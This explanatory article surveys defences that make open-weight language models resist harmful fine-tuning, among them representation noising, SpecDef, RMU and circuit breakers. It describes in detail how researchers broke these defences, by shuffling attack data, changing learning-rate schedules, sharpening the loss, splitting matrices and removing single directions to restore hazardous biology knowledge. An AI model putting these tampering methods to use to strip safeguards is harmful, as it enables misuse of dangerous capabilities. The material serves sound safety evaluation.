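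Ordinary training may be unable to reduce I(X;Z) at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a randomly initialised transformer gives different prompts different final activations, and that gradient descent preserves this property. They then ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer by trying candidate tokens at each position, in order, until the resulting activation matches.

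If the activations identify the prompt, I(X;Z) equals H(X), the full uncertainty about the prompt, in both the defended and undefended models. The result doesn't quite cover RepNoise, because it concerns the running sum that passes from layer to layer, while the noise loss targets the feed-forward updates. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, whereas RepNoise uses the Adam optimiser, and rounding can make distinct activations coincide. Two activations may also differ too slightly for later layers to use the difference. But if a defence works by making information hard to use, mutual information is the wrong measure of its success, because it counts everything an ideal reader could extract.

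Suppose a defence gives every harmful prompt its own fixed random vector of 4,096 numbers. A linear layer can learn to map each of up to 4,096 such vectors to any output, because random vectors in that many dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. An attacker's dataset may contain far more tokens than that, but the attacker can train the other layers too. So the vectors would not stop the attacker from fitting the training set.

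Random activations would make it hard for fine-tuning to generalise to new prompts. A gradient step on one prompt changes the layer's output for another in proportion to the dot product of their activations. A random vector's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another random vector is typically around 64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If 1,000 training prompts all push the model towards compliance, their combined effect on a new prompt is as likely to push it away from compliance as towards it. In an ordinary model, harmful requests have features in common, so their dot products tend to be positive and the pushes add up.

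Such a model could memorise the attacker's examples and still give harmless or meaningless answers to new questions. This would count as resistance because the harmfulness score is measured on unseen questions. But minimising MMD doesn't guarantee this outcome either. The pooled activations could become Gaussian while similar prompts kept similar activations, and training on old prompts would then still carry over to new ones. So it is unsurprising that the noise loss gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues removed the ascent loss.

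### What a fine-tuner can rebuild

Even activations that carry no information about the input might not stop a fine-tuner. For example, consider a network with two weights, a and w, that computes the activation z = ax and then the output wz. The input x always equals the target y, which is 1 or −1. If a defence sets a to 0 and leaves w at 1, z is 0 for every input, so I(X;Z) is zero.

The gradient for w is the error times z, which is 0. The gradient for a is the error times w times x, or −y × 1 × x = −1 for both inputs, so the next step raises a and z carries information again. The network stays stuck only if w is also 0, because the error then can't reach a.

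A transformer leaves a fine-tuner other routes for learning, because the noise loss doesn't act directly on the running sum that each feed-forward block takes as input, and the residual connection carries the error signal back past each block. A defender could try to block these routes by making later layers unresponsive to anything from harmful text, but those layers also process harmless text, which the stability loss trains the model to keep handling. Noise could still slow relearning, because the fine-tuner has to rebuild useful activations before later layers can use them. How much depends on the size of the gradients and of the steps the fine-tuner can safely take.

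### The parallel with obfuscated gradients

Some earlier defences, built for image classifiers, worked by spoiling gradients. Very slight changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier err, and attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences against such attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but left the classifier vulnerable.

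Athalye and colleagues found three causes of spoiled gradients. Some defences included operations with no derivative or an incorrect one. Others added randomness, which made a single gradient estimate unreliable. In others, the computation was so deep that the gradients vanished or exploded. After adapting the attack to each cause, they fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Without any extra adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, the accuracy of the six fell to 9% or less. Adversarial training does not depend on spoiled gradients, and a classifier trained this way still had 47% accuracy in one of their tests.

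RepNoise doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since its operations are differentiable and the released model isn't random. Its supporters still make the same kind of claim, that an attacker who follows the gradient will make no progress. But a fine-tuner has an advantage over someone attacking an image classifier, who can change only the input, because the fine-tuner can change the weights that produce the bad gradients.

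A clearer example among defences for language models is tamper attack resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that when TAR resisted an attack, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the loss spiked. They suspected that the resulting updates were damaging the model before it could learn anything. When they repeated the attack with a learning rate that rose more gradually and later declined, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. The large gradients had protected the model only against an attacker who began with large steps.

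Qi and colleagues didn't trace RepNoise's resistance to the same cause, but they found that the outcome of an attack could depend on the order of the training examples. This is hard to explain if the defence had removed what the fine-tuner needed, because shuffling a dataset adds no information to it.

Athalye and colleagues suggested five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a stronger attack doing no better than a weaker one, but cautioned that these signs might miss some cases. Others began treating them as a sufficient test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients. A fine-tuning defence that passes similar checks could have the same problem.

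### Curvature and the speed of fine-tuning

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later set mutual information aside and studied directly how many steps a fine-tuner needs. They consider three ways to increase that number. A defender could trap training in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. The defender could start the weights further from the harmful solution, but pretrained weights are already close to the solutions of many tasks, and gradient ascent has not moved them far enough to help. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

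High curvature in one direction slows gradient descent in the others. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²) for two weights a and b. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 0.02, because each step in a then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. At a safe rate of 0.01, b shrinks by 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If the curvature along a rises from 100 to 10,000, the safe rate falls to 0.0001 and halving b takes about 6,900 steps.

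A defender can create this curvature without changing the model's outputs. If a model multiplies an input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, changing them from 1 and 1 to 1,000 and 0.001 leaves their product the same but makes the output 1,000 times as sensitive to a change in w₂. For a squared loss, the curvature along w₂ becomes a million times as high. Rosati and colleagues apply this idea to whole weight matrices in a defence called SpecDef. It multiplies a matrix's largest singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions) and adds a layer that compensates.

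In tests of SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a multiplier of 10,000 made every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge diverge, at all five learning rates tested. Even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on standard benchmarks by no more than one point. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition.

The same paper also examines older defences, which provides the best available test of how RepNoise works. The singular values of the RepNoise model's weight matrices were close to those of the undefended model, so RepNoise hadn't created high curvature in the way SpecDef does. During attacks on several older defences, the gradients often started out larger than in the undefended model. In runs where RepNoise withstood the attack, the gradients later became small and the training loss stopped changing.

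This pattern supports neither of the original explanations. The large gradients at the start fit part of the theorem's explanation, but training stalled while the gradients were small. Fixed random vectors would have let the attacker keep lowering the loss by memorising the training data, but the loss stopped falling. Small gradients fit the idea that the fine-tuner had no signal, so Rosati and colleagues tried making the loss landscape steeper. They applied SpecDef with a multiplier of only 10, too low to cause divergence in most of the models. This left the models' outputs unchanged and added no knowledge.

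| Model | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 46% after 510 steps | 63% after about 26 steps |
| Undefended | 61% after 100 steps | 63% after 20 steps |

The percentages are scores on the WMDP biology questions, and attacks stopped once a model passed 60%. Sharpening the loss almost closed the gap between the two models. If RepNoise had removed what the fine-tuner needed, rescaling the weights would not have restored it. The training data could have supplied the missing knowledge, but the defended model should then have stayed well behind the undefended one. Sophia, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature, gave a similar result. At the same learning rate, it needed about 30 steps on the RepNoise model and 20 on the undefended one.

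They also tested whether random variation between batches was hiding a useful gradient. Averaging over more examples per step would have revealed one, but this made little difference for most of the defences. It did help against a model whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its original training data, so the test can detect a hidden gradient when one exists.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that the older defences work through alignment. A weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. If training moves the signals from harmful text into directions that the matrices shrink, the loss on harmful text becomes nearly flat, while the loss on other text stays much the same. This would explain how RepNoise can obstruct harmful fine-tuning but allow harmless fine-tuning. It is still a hypothesis, because they inferred the alignment from the gradients and the success of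 their attacks. In addition, the sharpening tests concerned biology knowledge in Llama 3 models, whereas the original RepNoise experiments concerned harmful answers from Llama 2.

Rosati and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about the network, an attacker can undo even deliberate control of curvature by splitting each affected matrix into several layers that share the stretching between them. For example, a stretching factor of a million becomes two factors of 1,000 or three of 100. In general, splitting every matrix into k layers reduces the largest factor M to its k-th root. The model grows in proportion to k, so each training step takes more compute, but the attacker can use a normal learning rate again.

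The test used a small model with 360 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters as the defended model had, and undoing one of 10 million required about ten times as many. Against the largest multiplier, the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might deter someone with little money or expertise, but a well-funded attacker could easily afford it. The flatness that seems to protect RepNoise is even easier to undo, because sharpening the loss by a factor of ten was enough.

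## Does a model treated with representation noising resist harmful fine-tuning?

RepNoise can protect a model against harmful fine-tuning, but small changes to the attack or the defence often break that protection. In the original experiments by Rosati and colleagues, a treated Llama 2 model stayed close to harmless through six attacks, most of which made the untreated model comply with harmful requests. They also reported several attacks that succeeded, and Qi and colleagues later overcame the same model's protection by shuffling the attacker's training data. In tests on newer models in 2025 and 2026, a short run of fine-tuning was usually enough to remove the protection.

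### The main experiment

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat using 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on harmful answers from the same dataset. They varied the strength of the attack by using 1,000 or 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ or 8 × 10⁻⁵. Each attack made one pass through the data. The model then answered 300 harmful questions, and a classifier scored each answer for harmfulness.

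The same attacks were also run on models with other defences. Gradient ascent uses only the ascent loss, while adversarial loss combines it with the stability loss but leaves out the noise loss. Security Vectors keeps a harmful add-on attached to the model during fine-tuning, so that the model has little left to learn. This works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning, so it could not protect published weights.

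| Attack | Undefended | RepNoise | Security Vectors | Adversarial loss | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Low rate, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Low rate, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Middle rate, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
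| High rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| High rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the RepNoise model never scored above 0.13. Gradient ascent and adversarial loss helped against the weakest attack but not the strongest.

GPT-4o-mini also rated the answers on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original model averaged 1.23. After the strongest attack, the undefended model averaged 4.27 and the RepNoise model 1.81. The ratings correlated well with the classifier's scores (0.77), so the result isn't an artifact of the classifier.

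The defender and the attacker used the same examples, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for a defender. They report that RepNoise's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but each score came from a single training run, so the test cannot measure how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

They also tried some learning rates between those in the table. At 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, the attack left the RepNoise model unable to produce fluent text, so it scored 0.00. The undefended model stayed fluent and scored 0.72 and 0.77.

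### Toxic text and unseen categories of harm

The second set of attacks trained the model to continue toxic comments. Rosati and colleagues had only 351 examples, which they used for both the defence and the attack, making four passes through the data each time. Perspective, an automatic rater built for moderating online comments, scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.40 at the low learning rate, 0.74 at the middle one and 0.71 at the high one. The RepNoise model's score fell from 0.17 to 0.00, 0.05 and 0.07 at the same three rates.

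Oddly, training on toxic text made the defended model less toxic than before, perhaps because its output had degenerated here too. Adversarial loss also gave a score of 0.00 at the low rate, but 0.77 and 0.78 at the other two.

To test generalization, Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories of harm (crime, privacy, toxicity, violence and sexually explicit material) from the defence and attacked with 1,000 examples from each. Across the three learning rates, the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81, and the RepNoise model scored between 0.00 and 0.14. They also defended the model with 5,000 randomly chosen examples and attacked it with 5,000 others. The RepNoise model then scored at most 0.12, compared with up to 0.76 for the undefended model.

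This shows that the defender doesn't need the attacker's exact examples. But all the examples came from BeaverTails, so the unseen categories had the same style of question and answer as those used in the defence.

The defence also needed a lot of data. When Rosati and colleagues used only 1,000 pairs, the scores after the six attacks ranged from 0.28 to 0.73, so the model was hardly more resistant than an undefended one. With 2,500 pairs, it withstood every attack except the strongest, which raised its score to 0.68.

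### Effects on harmless use

RepNoise did little damage to the model's performance on standard capability tests. On seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, truthfulness, ethics and social bias, every score was within 0.02 of the original model's. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.45.

Performance fell more on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of these questions and the RepNoise model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model gave some of the answer but also objected to the question. These rose from 4% to 17%. A user would probably notice the drop in full answers, which affected about one in six harmless questions, although Rosati and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as small.

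To test whether the RepNoise model could still learn harmless tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it and the original Llama 2 on five tasks that involve turning ordinary text into structured data. One task takes a description of a video game and lists its name, release year, genre and so on. Llama 2 did badly on all five tasks before training, so it had room to improve. Scores measured word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1. On the video game task, the original model improved from 0.19 to 0.83 and the RepNoise model from 0.20 to 0.83. The two models' final scores differed by at most 0.01 on every task.

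The harmless training serves as a control for the main experiment. It used the high learning rate and a single pass, as some of the attacks did, and the video game dataset had only about 5,100 training examples. The model still learned under these conditions, so RepNoise hadn't made it impossible to train in general.

Rosati and colleagues then attacked the models trained on these tasks, using the low learning rate and 1,000 harmful examples. The undefended models reached between 0.55 and 0.75, above the 0.47 that the same attack produced without the harmless training. Four of the five RepNoise models stayed at or below 0.08. The fifth, trained on Dutch and English news, reached 0.27, so the harmless training may have weakened its defence.

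### Other models and garbled output

Rosati and colleagues repeated the six attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and on four Qwen 1.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The undefended models scored between 0.50 and 0.79. None of the RepNoise models scored above 0.12, and they scored 0.00 in 17 of the 30 attacks.

Many of the very low scores came from models whose output had degenerated. When asked whether it was all right to steal corn from the roadside, one attacked Qwen model replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The classifier correctly rates such an answer as harmless. Some of the zeros were refusals, though. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.00 after one attack, but it still answered the same question fluently and advised against stealing.

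A model that produces garbled text is useless to the attacker, so the attack counts as a failure. But this is weaker evidence for the defence than a fluent refusal, because an attacker who sees the output collapse knows to try different settings. With TAR, a gentler start to training was enough to undo much of the protection. The capability and trainability tests covered only the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so they don't show whether the other models could still learn harmless tasks without collapsing.

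### Attacks that the authors found to work

Rosati and colleagues put the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" on the slide presenting their main results at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Their paper describes several ways this happened.

Stronger fine-tuning broke the defence. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate just under four times the highest one in the main experiment, the harmfulness score reached 0.74. A second pass through the data also broke the defence at the high learning rate. Even higher learning rates ruined the model's writing, but the successful attacks used rates well below those.

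The defence also failed against questions from a different source. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories. They resemble the questions in BeaverTails but differ in format, and a few categories, such as malware, have no counterpart there. Rosati and colleagues defended a model with BeaverTails as before, then attacked it with 100 examples, making 25 passes through them.

| Data used in the defence | Data used in the attack | Harmfulness after attack |
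|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails, then 230 other HEx-PHI examples | HEx-PHI | 0.01 |

The protection therefore failed when the data changed slightly, though a small amount of the right data restored it. The two datasets differed in their answers as well as their questions. A small 2023 model wrote the harmful answers in BeaverTails, while a successfully attacked Llama 2 wrote those for HEx-PHI. RepNoise may block only a particular style of harmful answer, which an attacker could easily avoid. Since a developer can't know which dataset an attacker will choose, this failure matters more in practice than the success on unseen BeaverTails categories.

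Protection carried over even less well between kinds of harm. A model defended with BeaverTails and attacked with toxic comments reached toxicity scores of 0.63, 0.65 and 0.68 at the three learning rates. At the low rate, its score was worse than the undefended model's 0.40. A model defended with toxic comments and attacked with BeaverTails resisted somewhat better, scoring 0.05 at the low rate, 0.43 at the middle rate and 0.64 at the high rate.

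Rosati and colleagues also tried RepNoise on the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. It reduced the model's harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack. The low-rate attack with 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the untreated base model. The high-rate attack with 1,000 examples raised it to 0.73. RepNoise apparently needs a model that already has refusals to preserve. Li and colleagues similarly found that the effectiveness of fine-tuning defences in general depended on the model's architecture and its prior safety training.

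### Sensitivity to settings and random seeds

Small changes to the defence's training could also break it. The table gives harmfulness scores after the strongest attack in the main experiment, with one training setting changed at a time. The weight β probably multiplies the noise loss, although the paper's definitions of it conflict.

| Change to the defence | Harmfulness after the strongest attack |
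|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| β raised from 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β lowered from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

Applying RepNoise for longer made the defence worse, so a developer can't simply train more to be safe. The only way to find out whether a particular setting works is to attack the resulting model. Rosati and colleagues did this when they chose the settings for their main model, and they report the search results for an attack that also appears in their main table. The main result therefore partly reflects selection, because it includes the score on a test used to choose the settings.

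The random seed should matter least, because it fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as which noise vectors are drawn. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the effect of changing the seed. According to the text, seed 17 produced an especially strong defence. It held at every learning rate with 10,000 examples until the model's writing broke down, and it held through three passes at the high rate. But in the table of seed results, the strongest attack raised the seed 17 model's score to 0.77, and even the high-rate attack with 1,000 examples raised it to 0.79.

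In both accounts, the model with seed 7 failed under the strongest attack, so either one or two of the three seeds produced a defence that failed. Rosati and colleagues left averages over seeds out of the main results because of this sensitivity to the seed. They also write that "the random seeds were cherry-picked", but they seem to have left out the word "not", since the rest of the sentence explains that they used the standard seed of 42 throughout.

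### Which parts of the loss matter

To see what each part of RepNoise contributed, Rosati and colleagues removed the noise loss and the ascent loss in turn.

| Training | Low rate, 1,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without the noise loss | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Without the ascent loss | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

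The row labels here follow the paper's text because the labels in its table are misleading. The table labels the second row "w/ noise" and the third "w/ ascent", where "w/" must mean "without". The caption describes the table as showing the effect of removing the terms, and Rosati and colleagues write that noise without ascent was worse than no defence at all, which fits only the third row. Reading "w/" as "with" would wrongly suggest that the ascent loss was useless and that the noise loss provided most of the defence.

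Without the ascent loss, the model was much easier to attack than an undefended one at the low rate and about as easy at the high rate. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may remove irrelevant information and make the useful information easier to learn from. This explanation is a guess, but the result counts against the idea that noisy activations alone protect a model.

The evidence for including the noise loss is weak. Removing it raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.71, but changing the random seed while keeping the noise loss had just as large an effect. Each row reports only one run, so the increase could be due to either the missing loss or chance variation between runs. The evidence for the ascent loss is better, because the model without it failed against the weakest attack, while all three seeds of the full method withstood a somewhat stronger one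 (1,000 examples at the middle rate), scoring between 0.09 and 0.12.

The adversarial-loss model in the main experiment also had no noise loss, but it did worse than the model in the second row, scoring 0.77 against the high-rate attack with 1,000 examples. This is probably because it lacked two other features of RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues tested separately. When they computed the ascent loss only at the end of the network instead of at every layer, scores after the six attacks ranged from 0.38 to 0.69. When they stopped masking the shared question, the scores became erratic, at 0.00, 0.04 and 0.09 against three of the attacks and between 0.67 and 0.74 against the others. This table has the same problem with its labels.

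### The re-evaluation

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published an independent test of the RepNoise model that Rosati and colleagues had released. They used the kind of attack that Rosati and colleagues claimed the model could resist, with the same three learning rates, two dataset sizes, code, training data and harmfulness classifier.

The original code always presented the attack examples in the same order, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating an attack gave exactly the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this code unchanged. They then ran every attack five times, shuffling the examples into a different order for each run.

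The published scores fell within the range of the five runs. But at the middle and high learning rates, the most damaging run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original result was therefore accurate for one ordering of the data but misleading about others. The search for defence settings may have made this worse by favouring settings that happened to suit that ordering.

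The worst run matters most for published weights, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep whichever model works best. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. Rosati and colleagues estimate that an attack with 10,000 examples costs at most 1.40 Canadian dollars in computing time, so five attempts would cost at most seven dollars.

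Qi and colleagues next repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's widely used trainer instead of the original custom code. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

One difference between the two trainers was an error in the original code. Texts in a training batch have to be the same length, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It should have left the padding out of the loss, but it counted both the padding and the question. If a harmful answer had 40 tokens, the question 20 and the padding 140, only a fifth of the tokens counted would have come from the answer. Part of each update would have trained the model to predict the question and the padding, which probably made the attacks weaker than they appeared. Qi and colleagues did not test this error separately from the other differences, so its exact effect is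 unknown.

They also found two problems with the data. BeaverTails often contains several answers and safety labels for the same question, and the original selection relied on individual labels instead of a majority vote. Some harmless examples may therefore have ended up among the harmful ones. More seriously, 75.3% of the test set also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues wrote that they always tested attacked models on unseen examples.

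This overlap could have made RepNoise look worse or better than it was. An attacked model might give a harmful answer because it had memorised that answer during the attack, or refuse a question because RepNoise had trained it to refuse that exact question.

Qi and colleagues built an attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two or with the defence's training data. They attacked the models with either 1,000 examples or the full set, using the standard trainer, and found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one. Because all the examples still came from BeaverTails, this result contradicts the original finding that the defence generalizes to unseen examples from the same source.

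Qi and colleagues described RepNoise as an early contribution to a hard problem. They thought further work might improve it and accepted that it might make attacks harder in some cases, but they objected to broad claims of durability. They compared such claims with the certification of safes, where one common rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model's developer could make a similarly limited claim, for example that ordinary customers are less likely to remove the safeguards by accident. RepNoise would need more work to support even that claim, since in their tests fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's harmful answers.

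### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have mostly used RepNoise as a baseline for other methods. *Panacea* (2025) compared it with ordinary safety training and another defence, using fine-tuning data that was 90% harmless and 10% harmful. This mix is closer to what a company might receive through a fine-tuning service than an entirely harmful dataset would be. The paper concludes that defences applied before fine-tuning still fail as the number of training steps increases.

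In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues, including Rosati, tried to use RepNoise to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rather than to preserve refusals. They trained the model on 1,600 biology texts and up to 1,600 ordinary Wikipedia texts, saved eight versions during training and chose the one that best combined removal with general ability.

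| Model | WMDP biology score | After the best prompt-based attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so RepNoise removed most of the model's measurable knowledge. Five attacks that changed only the input recovered almost none of it. But the most effective of six attacks that changed the model's weights or activations brought the score to within six percentage points of the original model's under the same kind of attack. Fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering knowledge across the removal methods that Che and colleagues tested. RepNoise might therefore help a developer who offers the model only through a chat interface, but it would help much less if the developer published the weights. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 64% to 59%.

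By 2026, the method's creators had accepted the criticism. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues write that existing defences of this kind "fail under systematic evaluation", citing Qi and colleagues and their own new results. After they applied RepNoise to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it scored 33% on the WMDP biology questions. They then tried to restore its knowledge at five learning rates. The defence held only at the lowest rate. At each of the other four, the model's score passed 60% after an average of 30 to 40 steps.

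## What other ways are there to make harmful activations useless?

A defender can disrupt harmful activations without making them resemble noise. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes them all towards one fixed vector. Representation rerouting turns each one away from its original direction, and contrastive representation learning gathers them in a region far from the harmless ones. All three make a model harder to misuse through prompts, which was their developers' main aim. There is much less evidence on whether their effects survive further training. When RMU's developers tested an early version of their method, fine-tuning restored the removed knowledge.

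The examples below use a layer with only two coordinates, which is enough to show how the methods differ. The original activation on a harmful token is (3, 4), which has length 5.

### RMU: one target for every activation

Li and colleagues introduced RMU alongside the WMDP benchmark, to remove the hazardous knowledge that the benchmark measures. Before training, they draw one random vector u, scale it to length 1 and keep it fixed. The loss has one part for the forget set, the texts whose content the model should lose, and another for the retain set of ordinary text:

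RMU loss = ‖h′ − c × u‖² + retain weight × ‖r′ − r‖²

Here h′ is the current activation on forget-set text, and r′ and r are the current and original activations on retain-set text. The number c sets the length of the target. If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 20, the target is (16, 12). The forget part of the loss starts at 13² + 8² = 233 and reaches zero only when the activation equals the target.

All other harmful activations have the same target. If training succeeded completely, the layer would produce the same vector for all harmful text, and that vector would contain no information about which text produced it. RepNoise's noise loss penalises this kind of collapse, even though a complete collapse would remove information that can remain in activations that look like noise.

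RMU targets the running sum at a single layer, whereas RepNoise targets the feed-forward updates at every layer. Li and colleagues chose layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layer 15 in Yi-34B. To save memory, they trained only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. The forget set contained biology papers and passages about offensive computer security. They used Wikipedia text for the retain set because ordinary biology and computing texts might have retaught the model the removed information.

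On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 64% to 31% and the cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%; random guessing scores 25% on both. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only one point, to 57%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions halved, from 52% to 26%, so the method also removed harmless knowledge close to its target.

### Why the target's length and layer matter

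The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed harmful activations along a direction that ran from expert to novice. Li and colleagues computed this direction as the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and on "You are an expert at" the same topic. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so RMU uses a random direction.

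One likely reason is that transformers rescale the running sum to a standard size before each block processes it. Suppose two harmful activations are (3, 4) and (4, 3), and training makes the layer add (160, 120) to both, giving (163, 124) and (164, 123). Scaled to length 1, these are about (0.796, 0.605) and (0.800, 0.600), whereas the original activations would have been (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Later blocks therefore receive two almost identical vectors. But subtracting (160, 120) from the unscaled sums fully restores the original difference. An outside analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, similarly found that removing a single direction from the running sum in real RMU models recovered much of the hazardous knowledge.

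The right length varies greatly between models. Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but to 300 for Yi-34B. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and late layers.

The residual connection may be responsible for this failure. The trained layers can lengthen the running sum by adding the same large vector for every harmful token, but to shorten it they have to cancel what the earlier layers added, which differs from token to token. The formula alone doesn't explain the failure, since its minimum is at c × u whether the activation starts out longer or shorter.

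Huu-Tien and colleagues also measured how a disturbance at one layer affects the layers after it. In three untreated models, the relative effect shrank with depth. They concluded that a later layer needs a larger disturbance to produce equally random output.

Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to the original activation's length:

adaptive target = β × ‖h‖ × u

With β = 4, the activation (3, 4) still goes to (16, 12), but (6, 8), which is twice as long, goes to (32, 24). Huu-Tien and colleagues report that this scaling made unlearning effective in most layers without extra computation.

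Their analysis also explains why RMU models produce nonsense. If every harmful activation equals c × u plus a small error, the scores for the next token depend mainly on c × u and hardly at all on the prompt, and the error adds random variation to those scores. They also found that RMU makes it hard for an attacker to find which prompt changes would help. This protects against automated prompt attacks, but it resembles the obfuscated gradients that made earlier defences for image models look stronger than they were.

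### Random vectors, gradient ascent and side effects

Another variant, the random steering vector, keeps the original activation and adds a random vector to it. With an added vector of (16, −12), for example, (3, 4) would go to (19, −8). Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, used this idea to connect activation methods with gradient ascent. If the loss on harmful text curves upwards around an activation, a small random displacement raises the loss on average:

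average loss after displacement ≈ original loss + ½ × variance × total curvature

For example, if the loss is h² and the displacement is either −0.1 or 0.1, an activation at 1 moves to 0.9 or 1.1. The average loss rises from 1 to (0.81 + 1.21) / 2 = 1.01. The formula also gives an increase of 0.01, because the variance is 0.01 and the curvature is 2. Disturbing activations and raising the prediction loss may therefore have overlapping effects in RepNoise, which uses both. The approximation holds only for small displacements, though, and RMU often makes large ones.

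The same paper describes a side effect in which a single token from the forget set can disrupt the model's answer to an otherwise harmless question. Huu-Tien and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because training has tied the token to the random target. As a remedy, they add a little Gaussian noise to the activations on *harmless* text during unlearning, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances.

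Despite these problems, RMU remains a common starting point. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and its adaptive variant. In its tests on two larger models, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method only with RMU, and its method scores lower on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that existing methods disturb all features of an activation, and proposes a selective version.

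### Representation rerouting: a change of direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dispensed with the fixed target. Their method, representation rerouting, penalises only the similarity between an activation's new direction and its original one:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between h′ and h)

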